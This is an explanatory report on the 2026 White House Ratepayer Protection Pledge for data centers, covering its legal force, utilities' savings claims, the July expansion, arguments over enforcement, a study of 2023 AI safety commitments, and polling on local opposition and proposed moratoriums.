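These differences could matter in an argument about what the companies promised. The proclamation omits the word "new," for example, so it appears to cover existing data centers' energy demands too. The companies could fairly answer that they agreed to the pledge, not to Trump's summary of it.

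Trump writes that companies "must pay" the full cost of their energy and infrastructure in the proclamation's introduction, not in the part that follows the formal words "do hereby proclaim." That part contains only two numbered statements. One declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States." The other records that seven technology companies have accepted its terms. Trump sets no penalty and does not direct any agency to act. He cites no particular statute as his authority, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States."

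A presidential proclamation can have legal force only if the president has the power to impose what is in it. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that this power must come from the Constitution or a law passed by Congress. Immigration law, for example, lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners "by proclamation." Twelve days before the signing, Trump used a proclamation to put a temporary surcharge on imports (*Imposing a Temporary Import Surcharge To Address Fundamental International Payments Problems*, Federal Register, 2026).

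Without such a basis, a proclamation is "at best hortatory" for the general public, according to a 1957 House study quoted in the Library of Congress' *Presidential Proclamation 10000* (2022). That is, it urges people to do something but doesn't oblige them to. The library's example is Trump's 2020 proclamation of National Doctors Day, which encouraged Americans to observe the day with suitable ceremonies. The Justice Department has likewise described commemorative proclamations as "without legal force or effect." Proclamation 11014 also imposes no duty on the companies.

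The pledge does not change electricity rates. The Regulatory Assistance Project notes that it does not directly change state or federal policy either, though it calls the document "a constructive signpost" for people negotiating over data centers. Perkins Coie expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they divide costs, even for companies that haven't signed. A consumer advocate could quote the pledge's "guarantee" in a rate case and ask why a company was seeking weaker terms. The state commission could consider that, but it would still have to write any protection into the rates or contract.

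## The case that the pledge will protect households

The pledge's supporters include the White House, the seven companies, and many utilities and business groups. They rely more on the incentives behind the pledge than on its wording. They argue that a data center that covers its own costs can leave its neighbors with lower bills than they would have without it, and that technology companies need public goodwill too much to break their word.

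### Sharing the grid's fixed costs

Utilities favor this argument because it follows from the way they already set rates. If a data center covers the costs it adds and also contributes to the grid's fixed costs, other customers pay a smaller share of those fixed costs, as in the cheap case of the hypothetical utility. American Electric Power (AEP), one of the country's largest utility companies, puts this benefit at up to $16 billion over the life of its contracts with large customers (*$16 Billion in Cost Offsets Help Keep Power Affordable for Customers*, 2026). That figure covers only the AEP utilities that still own power plants.

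Entergy, a utility company in the South, has given the most detailed account. The day after the March signing, Entergy (2026) announced about $5 billion in savings over 20 years for 2.3 million customers in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That averages about $109 per customer a year, though the customers include businesses.

Entergy calculates the savings by comparing the revenue it expects from data centers during their initial contracts with the cost of serving them, including new power plants and transmission lines. The surplus covers costs that other customers would otherwise pay. Entergy calls this "Fair Share Plus." Chief executive Drew Marsh told CNBC, in an interview quoted by Moneywise, that the "plus" means data centers also pay some overhead and storm costs. In Louisiana, Entergy credits Meta with a 10% reduction in other customers' storm recovery and grid resilience costs.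 The contracts also require prepayments, collateral and penalties for leaving early.

Entergy's estimate has since grown. Marsh put the benefits at about $7 billion in July, according to Entergy, and the company now puts them at $7.5 billion on its data center web page. New deals probably explain most of the increase. The Louisiana figure rose from about $800 million in March to the $2.6 billion that Trump cited in July, and Entergy has announced at least $500 million in further savings from Google's project in Arkansas.

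Nearly all of this money is a forecast, but some has already reached customers in Mississippi. Entergy reports that bills there would have risen by $4.87 a month in July 2026 without a new rate plan, and that revenue from data centers such as Amazon's was a primary reason they didn't. Entergy is replacing power plants that are about 50 years old, so Amazon is sharing a cost that other customers would otherwise have paid alone. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) disputes the benefit, citing an estimate by the consultancy Synapse that investments for data centers could already be costing Mississippi households about $11 a month.

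Supporters have a better example in Georgia, where the utility has accepted some of the risk. In December 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission allowed Georgia Power, a subsidiary of Southern Company, to add 9,885 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers. The commission's staff had worried about stranded costs because data centers had not signed contracts for all of that power. According to the commission, Georgia Power agreed to provide a financial backstop. The utility also promised that data center revenue would lower a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031.

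In August 2026 Georgia Power raised this to at least $15 a month, or $180 a year, in a joint letter with the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). The increase accompanied a contract to supply OpenAI with 3,200 megawatts, which the commission approved, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. The higher amount depends on the commission also approving enough other large contracts to cover the new capacity.

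Two terms in the letter make this firmer than an ordinary forecast. Georgia Power will assume a minimum amount of revenue from large customers when it calculates everyone else's rates for those three years. If the revenue falls short, the company would presumably absorb the difference. If a data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 megawatts to make up any resulting shortfall during the rest of the contract term.

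The $15 may not be a cut from current rates. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) explained that the original $8.50 meant rates lower "than they otherwise would have been." A household whose bill would have been $190 a month in 2029 would instead pay $175, which could still be more than it pays now. Data centers also did not produce the $4-a-month decrease that Georgia households received in June 2026, which Georgia Power's *We're Lowering Rates for Our Customers* attributes to a settlement over fuel and storm costs.

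The table compares the main claims. The Michigan figure comes from Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, and the Indiana figure from the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026).

| Utility company | Claimed benefit to other customers | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP (several states) | Up to $16 billion | Life of the contracts | Not given |
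| Entergy (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | $7.5 billion | 20 years | $375 million |
| Georgia Power | $2.85 billion | 2029–2031 | $950 million |
| DTE Energy (Michigan, Google contract only) | $1.7 billion | 20 years | $85 million |
| NiSource (Indiana) | At least $1.4 billion | 15 years | $93 million |

These are the utilities' own estimates, and each depends on a guess about what bills would have been without the data centers. Latitude Media also found that the utility deals the White House took credit for in July all predated the pledge. The deals still suggest that this approach is practical and that other utilities could copy it. Latitude Media acknowledges that the pledge may encourage "laggard states and utilities" to do so.

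### Selling surplus power

Trump and Sacks argue that data centers will lower prices by adding more electricity than they use. In July, Trump said, "They're going to have a lot of electricity left over ..." according to a transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). The technology trade group NetChoice makes the same argument in *Tech Signs the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

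The companies can do this and make a profit. Suppose a region needs 10,000 megawatts for an hour, and the most expensive plant it needs charges $60 per megawatt-hour. A technology company has a 1,000-megawatt plant but needs only 700 megawatts for its data center, so it offers the other 300 at its running cost of $35. The grid operator can then do without the $60 plant, and the price for everyone falls to, say, $50. Buyers save $100,000 in that hour, and the company earns $15 above its running cost on each megawatt-hour it sells.

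Companies also have ordinary reasons to own spare capacity. A data center rarely draws its full power, and a company may fill a new campus with servers over several years while its power plant opens all at once. But the surplus shrinks as the campus fills, and it may be smallest on hot afternoons, when the data center needs the most cooling and other customers most need the power.

Supporters have few examples of surplus sales so far. One of the closest is in Arkansas, where Google agreed to support a 600-megawatt solar farm and a 350-megawatt battery that will serve all of Entergy's customers in the state. OpenAI's contract in Georgia could relieve the grid in another way, by letting Georgia Power cut deliveries to the data center by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand peaks. That reduces the need for new plants even if OpenAI never sells any electricity.

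Whether this would lower prices depends on how fast demand grows. Boak and Daly (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that the companies' own generation might not be enough to offset rising demand.

### The cost of breaking a public promise

Kratsios said in March that the companies had made themselves accountable to the president and the public. In remarks published by the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies earn communities' trust over time and that the pledge is part of the foundation for it.

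A hyperscaler builds many data centers, and each typically needs local permits, a grid connection and often a state commission's approval. Saving $50 million by leaving one town's ratepayers with the cost of a transmission line would be a bad trade if the next county heard about it and rejected a $5 billion project. The company would also risk angering a president who has offered it fast federal permits. Meta's Dina Powell McCormick acknowledged the commercial value of the promise in March, saying that it gave companies "the certainty we need to keep up the momentum."

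The R Street Institute offers some support for this view. It describes the companies' concession on new supply as apparently "the price of retaining a social license to operate," so the companies presumably value public tolerance.

Reputation works only if people can find out what a company did. The pledge lacks that kind of reporting, and Georgia again comes closest to supplying it. Georgia Power has agreed to publish a summary of each large contract it submits for review and to report twice a year on how its data center customers are performing.

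### Leaving the method to each region

Some supporters see the pledge's lack of legal force as an advantage. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favors limited government, called the voluntary approach "welcome and sensible" because companies can choose whether to invest in generation, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates with utilities.

The best method varies by place. In Texas, the developer Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt campus entirely from its own gas plant and batteries, according to the White House. In Wisconsin, developers including QTS are paying the utility Alliant Energy for the power and infrastructure they need.

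Supporters also disagree about which system protects households best. Entergy credits state oversight of utilities that own their power plants with protecting households, and blames deregulation for higher bills elsewhere. The R Street Institute considers monopoly utilities the main obstacle and wants to let data centers choose their own power suppliers. Both can endorse the pledge because it does not require either system.

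Sacks adds that the pledge lets construction continue, whereas a ban would halt a building boom that he says is raising wages and creating jobs for blue-collar workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) likewise endorses the principle that data center operators "should pay their own way" and calls data centers critical infrastructure.

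The argument for flexibility is sound, but a promise doesn't have to be voluntary to be flexible. A state could require data centers to cover their costs and let them choose how. The supporters' best evidence also comes from places where regulators were already involved. Georgia's protections rest on commission orders, and Entergy's contracts went through state commissions.

### The July expansion

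On July 23, 2026, Trump announced a large expansion of the pledge at Environmental Protection Agency headquarters. Boak and Daly reported that 23 governors had signed, along with at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The utilities included NextEra Energy, Duke Energy, AEP, Southern Company and Pacific Gas & Electric, and the developers included Equinix and Digital Realty.

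Other counts from that day are higher. Trump spoke of more than 220 signers, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers. The count of electricity sellers probably includes rural cooperatives, which the White House lists separately from utilities. The White House now puts the total at more than 300 organizations on its pledge page, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*. Anthropic is not on the list.

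The White House says the utilities that signed deliver roughly 80% of the power used in American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby." The 80% figure doesn't measure how much power technology companies have paid for or how many customers have new protections in their rates.

All 23 governors who signed are Republicans. Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont are the only Republican governors who did not sign, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). DeSantis had already signed a state law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Democratic governors said the White House had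 not contacted them.

The governors of some of the states that matter most did not sign the pledge. Virginia's governor did not, though the state has the world's largest concentration of data centers and its main utility, Dominion Energy, signed. Only four of the 13 governors in PJM's territory signed: those of Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. All 13 had joined the administration's January agreement on paying for new power plants, so a broader coalition was possible.

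On its page for the pledge, the White House acknowledges that skeptics, including *The Wall Street Journal*, questioned whether anyone could enforce the promise when state regulators and the buyers and sellers of electricity set power prices. It presents the expansion as its answer, saying the pledge "now has commitments from every one of them."

This argument has some logic because only the customers had signed in March, and many of the utilities that write their rates have since publicly accepted the same principle. If a utility proposes rates that shift costs to households, a governor or consumer advocate can point to the commitment it signed.

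But the White House overstates its claim by treating governors as the regulators. No state utility commission is on its list of signers. Some governors have influence over their commissions, but in Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors joined Trump at the event, voters elect the commissioners.

### The limit in the addendum

The new signers' promise is also weaker than the original. In an addendum to the White House text, they pledge to implement its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." Only the governors' names appear below the addendum in the published copy, but "respective positions" suggests the White House wrote it for signers with different powers.

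A governor could keep this promise by backing a new law, appointing sympathetic commissioners where state law allows it, or merely speaking in favor of the principle. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, notes in *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill* that South Carolina Governor Henry McMaster's signature cannot change a rate or a utility contract. One bill before the state's legislature in August would have banned utilities from charging other classes of customers for a large customer's added costs, and would have required minimum payments for at least 20 years. The addendum does not commit McMaster to supporting it.

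Utilities can propose stricter rates, but they can also decide their existing ones are enough. In statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), PPL said its utilities already had enforceable tariffs for large customers, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric cited one it had proposed. Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking." Utilities can also still seek higher rates for costs unrelated to data centers.

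Many city-owned utilities and cooperatives can set their own rates without a state commission's approval, so they have less of an excuse for inaction. Their trade associations have a stronger excuse because they can only recommend policies to their members. The American Public Power Association signed "on behalf of public power," but each city still decides what its data centers pay.

A developer that rents its building to a technology company could agree to pay for the grid connection and recover the money through the rent. It could also argue that finding new power is the tenant's responsibility. If the tenant is one of the seven original companies, its March commitments may cover what the developer does not. If the tenant has signed nothing, the only promise that applies may be the developer's, which is to do what is possible in its position.

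## The case that the pledge is unenforceable

Most critics of the pledge object that nobody can make a company keep its word, so firmer wording in the July addendum would not satisfy them. Few of them object to its goal. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called the pledge "a pinky promise, nothing more" in a statement quoted by Latitude Media. *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a Pinky Swear*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a progressive think tank, lists audits, fines and public reporting among the things the White House could have included.

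Free-market critics agree. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute said the pledge and a related House bill "embrace the right goal, but neither has much force behind it."

### Who could enforce it

The legal argument rests on three facts: the pledge creates no legal duty, the companies that signed it in March don't set electricity rates, and the officials who do set them don't have to follow it. Trump had described the pledge as "mandatory," but companies can leave it at any time, according to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, said FERC has no authority to enforce the commitments. State commissions could write them into tariffs or connection agreements, he added, but "nothing in the pledge requires them to." A household that blames a data center for its higher bill can object in the utility's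 rate case, but the commission will decide that case under state law.

Harvard's Ari Peskoe told Politico that the White House was "putting this pledge on the wrong entities," according to Common Dreams. The July expansion added utilities but no state commissions.

Amanda Garcia, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Inside Climate News that even a pledge with an enforcement clause would be impractical, because hundreds of state and local officials make the decisions that matter. Her objection applies to CEPR's proposal as well as to the pledge. The White House would probably need an act of Congress to fine a company for shifting costs to households, but it could have asked every company, as a condition of signing, to publish what it had built and paid for.

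Klaus and MacCarthy offer the best reply. They consider the pledge a viable framework, built on separate rates and payment for unused power, that states must now turn into detailed rules. They also credit the pledge with changing the debate. Less than six months earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had sent FERC a 16-page directive on connecting data centers faster that did not contain the word "ratepayer." The Brookings Institution, which published their commentary, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors and says that donations did not influence the findings. Klaus and MacCarthy's argument doesn't depend on trusting these companies, because they want states to impose binding rules on them.

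North Carolina is an early test of this reply. On the day Duke Energy signed the pledge in July, Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson called on the company to accept a legally binding large-load tariff (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge*). Jackson said that "a promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," but he also argued that Duke's signature gave regulators a commitment that they could press the company to formalize.

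Duke had agreed days earlier, in a proposed rate settlement, to join a fast-track process to develop new rates for data centers. The pledge probably didn't lead to that step, though it could still help Jackson argue for stricter terms. It gives him no way to stop the residential rate increase proposed in the same settlement, which his office puts at about 9.5% over two years.

### Reputation and permits as sanctions

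Perkins Coie describes the main ways of enforcing the pledge as reputational and political. Such pressure can be expensive for a company. Klaus and MacCarthy report that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, representing $156 billion in potential investment. The average of more than $3 billion per project is far larger than most fines.

But a sanction enforces a promise only if a company can avoid the sanction by keeping the promise. Many residents oppose data centers for reasons unrelated to electricity bills. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the backers of a proposed data center with its own gas plant withdrew the proposal after residents fought it, even though the project might have met the pledge's supply commitment.

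Timing weakens the sanction too. A county has the most power over a company before construction begins, but any shifted costs may not appear on bills until years later. By then, the county can usually punish the company only by rejecting its next project. That threat does little to deter a developer that builds one data center and sells it.

### Proving that a company broke its word

The pledge has no baseline, so even a regulator with full legal power would struggle to prove that a company had broken the central promise about prices. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that the pledge could mean returning ratepayers to where they would have been without the data center boom, or it could exempt existing data centers, "with plenty of options in between."

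A price increase in Chicago shows how hard the calculation would be. In June 2025, before the pledge, the default rate for electricity supply there rose by 3 cents per kWh. The Regulatory Assistance Project estimates that this cost most households an extra $100 to $200 a year. The local utility, ComEd, attributed it mainly to PJM's capacity auction, and PJM's market monitor attributed much of the rise in auction prices to current and expected data centers. But slow permits, long waits for new power plants to connect and changes to the auction rules also contributed. An investigator would have to separate all of these from the effect of one company's new data centers.

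The evidence would also arrive late. Joseph Bowring, who leads PJM's market monitor, told Inside Climate News in March that the next capacity auction would affect prices for 2028–2029. Even if everyone carried out the pledge immediately, he said, bills would take at least two years to reflect it. In the meantime, the companies hold much of the relevant information. The Center for American Progress warns in *Trump's Voluntary 'Pledge' From Big Tech Offers No Real Protection* that they could "hide the true impacts" of their data centers.

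Without agreed measurements, people can also dismiss the pledge for opposite reasons. Brian Janous, Microsoft's former head of energy, called such promises "meaningless because data centers have been paying their own way from day one." The Sierra Club thinks companies still have to be made to pay.

The measurement argument is stronger against the promise about prices than against the promises about payments. A commission can check whether a data center's owner paid for a substation or signed a take-or-pay contract without knowing what bills would have been without the data center. A binding law that banned "price hikes" without defining them would have the same measurement problem as the pledge. Hartman and Chandler of the R Street Institute argue that calculating the exact benefits of a large transmission project for every customer is impractical, if not impossible. Regulators still divide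 the costs using approximate rules, and they could judge data centers the same way if they had access to the contracts and costs.

### What happened to the 2023 AI commitments

An earlier promise to the White House gives some idea of what technology companies do when nobody checks whether they comply. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on the safety and security of their AI systems, and nine more joined later. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, and all five were among the original signers of the power pledge.

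Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior. For each indicator, they searched for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

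The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These four and OpenAI, which all later signed the power pledge, averaged 73%. That is a better record than the phrase "pinky promise" suggests, though even OpenAI failed five of the 30 indicators.

The results for individual commitments are less encouraging. Every company published information about what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but this doesn't match its scores for individual companies.) Companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically.

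A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and some had good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scoring was also generous in places, because a company could earn a point for a constructive step even if it did other things that worked against the goal. The scores also cannot establish that the commitments caused any of the good behavior, since companies might have done the same without them.

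Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments should be precise, fit each company's role and allow public verification. They suggest, for example, that companies report on their actions six months after signing. The power pledge has no such requirement, so it repeats the main flaw they found in the 2023 commitments.

An AI company can test its own models without anyone's permission, but it needs the agreement of a utility, and usually a state commission, to change how it pays for electricity. This makes the pledge harder to keep than a promise to test models. It may also make the pledge easier to check, because the negotiations can produce public filings, which are evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the company. Researchers could use those filings to score the pledge's signers, at least on payments.

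The 2023 voluntary commitments had the advantage of outlasting binding policy. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally ended the commitments. They still have limited value if nobody monitors whether companies keep them.

### What utilities gain from building more

Another argument is that utilities, which must carry out much of the pledge, can earn less when data centers pay for equipment. Investor-owned utilities earn a regulated return on the equipment they own. A utility that invests $600 million in a transmission line with an allowed return of 7% earns $42 million in the first year. If a data center pays for the line up front, the utility has none of its own money invested in it and may earn little or nothing. Peskoe told the Salata Institute that this is one reason utilities, particularly in the East, oppose changing who pays for transmission.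 He added that reopening the question would start a "food fight" among customer groups.

Utilities also want to attract data centers, and they can offer better terms if other customers pay some of the cost. State officials may allow this because, as the Kleinman Center notes, a state with strict rules risks losing investment, jobs and tax revenue to its neighbors.

Ohio's binding rule for data centers has had a large effect, but it has not ended disputes over what other customers must pay for. After state regulators approved AEP Ohio's tariff for data centers, the utility's forecast of their demand fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Peskoe thinks the requirement to sign firm contracts drove away speculative projects. But industrial customers claim that the utility still exaggerates its forecast to justify billions of dollars in transmission lines, which all customers help pay for.

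Defenders can reply that utilities have always had this incentive and that state commissions exist to control it. Some utilities have also accepted more risk, as Georgia Power did when it agreed to provide a financial backstop. Hartman and Chandler are not convinced that special tariffs are enough. If a utility borrows heavily to serve data centers, lenders may charge it higher interest, which it can pass on to all its customers. On $10 billion of debt, an extra quarter of a percentage point costs $25 million a year. The pledge doesn't remove that risk, even if the companies pay every bill on time.

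### Whether the promise takes pressure off lawmakers

Some critics think the pledge could do harm by making binding rules seem unnecessary. In *Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026), the climate advocacy group Evergreen Action accuses Trump of letting the companies "write their own rules." Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that signers were opposing state efforts to force them to keep their promises.

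This argument works only if lawmakers were willing to pass something stronger and the pledge changed their minds. The history of the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to put parts of the pledge into federal law, only partly supports the argument. The House passed the bill 417–3 in September 2026. On September 30, a Senate motion to take it up failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted in favor.

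The bill would have required states to consider standards for charging data centers and other large customers for the grid upgrades they cause. States would have had a year to start considering them and two years to finish, but could have rejected them. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers cover their costs by law. Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win before the election. Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who led the effort in the Senate, said that "no other options remain" for lowering prices that day.

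Critics can fairly point out that a voluntary pledge led to a bill that states could also ignore. But the bill is weak partly because states control retail rates, as they did long before the pledge. Schumer's demand for a mandatory law also shows that the pledge had not persuaded Democrats to settle for less. By July, dozens of state legislatures and commissions had moved to make data centers pay their costs, according to Boak and Daly. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the federal bill to "largely reinforce" that trend. Households therefore lost little guaranteed protection when the bill stalled.

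## Public opposition to data centers and the case for a pause

Many opponents of data centers would object even to a binding version of the pledge, because it deals mainly with electricity costs. Even if a company paid for its own power plant and every grid upgrade without raising anyone's bill, its neighbors could still have to live with noise, pollution and the loss of farmland. They might also distrust the technology inside the data center.

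Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18, 2026, around the time the companies signed the pledge. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

In April, Gallup asked a separate panel to explain their views in their own words. Among opponents, 18% mentioned data centers' energy use and 18% mentioned water. About a fifth mentioned economic harm, which included higher utility bills and the use of taxpayers' money. A similar share mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as traffic, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself. Even if everyone who mentioned energy use or economic harm meant electricity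 bills, they would make up at most about 38% of opponents.

A later survey ranked bills higher. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centers. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a pollster's review of the November elections. OpenAI, one of the pledge's original signers, paid for the survey. Bills and grid strain again add up to 38% at most. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) likewise argues that many Americans care more about a data center's effect on life in their community than about electricity prices.

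Voters may expect data centers to raise their electric bills without making that their main objection. In a University of Houston poll cited by Lundry, 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data center would raise their electric bill. Voters also support the principle behind the pledge. In a July survey by Virginia Commonwealth University, nearly eight in ten registered voters in Virginia said data centers should pay additional fees to compensate for their electricity demand (Orlando, 2026, *VCU POLL*).

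That question tested the principle, not the pledge itself, and someone who wants data centers to pay more may still not want one nearby. In a better test, pollsters would tell half of the respondents that a proposed data center's owner will cover all its electricity costs, tell the other half nothing about costs, and compare opposition in the two groups.

### Opinion since the signing

Opposition grew after the companies signed the pledge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents opposed new data centers in their area in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Both figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction. A quarter of respondents gave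 that answer in the summer survey.

Growing hostility to AI doesn't explain the change. The share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 39%, statistically unchanged from the spring. Heavy users of AI were about as likely to oppose local data centers (60%) as people who had not used it in the past month (64%).

Opposition might have grown even faster without the pledge, and Annenberg finished its survey four days before Trump announced the July expansion. But Trump had said in March that the pledge would reverse communities' attitudes, and they had not reversed by the summer.

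Other polls show a similar trend. The table includes two series from Marquette Law School, one for Wisconsin and one national, both reported by The Center Square, a news service. The Virginia figures come from a Washington Post-Schar School poll. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) describes them as a sharp turn in a state that had welcomed the industry.

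| Poll | Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, national | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Marquette, national | Costs of data centers outweigh benefits | 62% (January 2026) | 69% (April 2026) |
| Marquette, Wisconsin | Costs of data centers outweigh benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 78% (August 2026) |
| Post-Schar, Virginia | Comfortable with a new data center in their community | 69% (2023) | 35% |

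In Wisconsin, most of the shift against data centers came before the pledge. The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reported that Marquette Law School's October poll of 846 registered voters found almost no difference between the parties. By February 2026, 70% of voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. The share among Democrats had risen from 56% to 85%, while the share among Republicans had barely changed, according to Marquette University's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). Charles Franklin, the poll's director, called it "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the poll's 14 years.

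### The argument for a pause

On March 25, three weeks after the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt data center construction nationwide. According to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by her office, the bill would bar companies from building new data centers or expanding existing ones until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects.

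The sponsors' case is mainly about AI. Sen. Bernie Sanders says in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Congress is "way behind" in understanding the technology and should not leave decisions about its future to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the sponsors want a law that makes AI safe and shares the wealth it creates. A halt would slow the companies while Congress wrote that law and give them a reason to accept it. On this view, the pledge is almost irrelevant, because a company can pay its full electricity costs without meeting any of these demands.

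The bill's weakness is that its pause has no end date. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reports that construction could resume only after Congress passed an AI law that explicitly lifted the halt. The Senate could not agree to take up the much weaker Ratepayer Protection Act in September, so the pause could last for years. Sanders and others who think AI is moving too fast may not mind a pause that long.

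Local campaigners more often argue about a particular site and who decides what happens there. In Monterey Park, California, residents said a proposed data center would cause noise and air pollution and raise electricity rates. The developer withdrew in March, but voters passed a ban in June. Amy Wong, who co-founded a local group that supported the ban, told Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that future city councils could not overturn it, even if developers paid to elect sympathetic candidates.

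*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at xAI's data center. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mahoney that companies were choosing "marginalized and predominantly Black communities." The pledge could make this problem worse, because a company that builds a gas plant next to its data center may keep the cost off household bills but add to the pollution nearby.

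Support for a pause extends well beyond these campaigners. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

### Jobs and the AI race

David Sacks and other opponents of a halt argue that it would end construction jobs and cede ground to other countries in AI. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says a national moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. After the Monterey Park vote, the coalition's Khara Boender told Governing that the ban made the area look "closed for business."

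The argument about the AI race is much stronger against a national halt than against a local ban. If Monterey Park rejects a data center, the company can build it in another state, and the United States loses little. If Congress stops all construction, the company has to wait or build abroad. The jobs argument applies in both cases, because a town that bans data centers loses the jobs even if they stay in the country.

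Neither argument is likely to win over the public easily. In Annenberg's survey, far more people expected AI to harm employment than to help it, and the same was true of US competition with China. But the employment question was about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of whether people value the construction work. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of those who favored a local data center mentioned jobs.

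### Blocked projects and official halts

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was at least 48 projects worth $156 billion. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, Fortune (2026) reported.

Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells detailed versions of these reports, counts delays together with cancellations, so some of the $130 billion in projects may still go ahead. But opponents have stopped some enormous projects. Prince William County in Virginia gave up its legal defense of the Digital Gateway, a planned campus of 37 buildings on 2,100 acres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses*.

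Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026. Maine nearly became the first state to adopt one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. In July, New York halted permits for large data centers for one year. Annenberg reports that Texas, whose Republican governor signed the pledge that month, also paused such permits.

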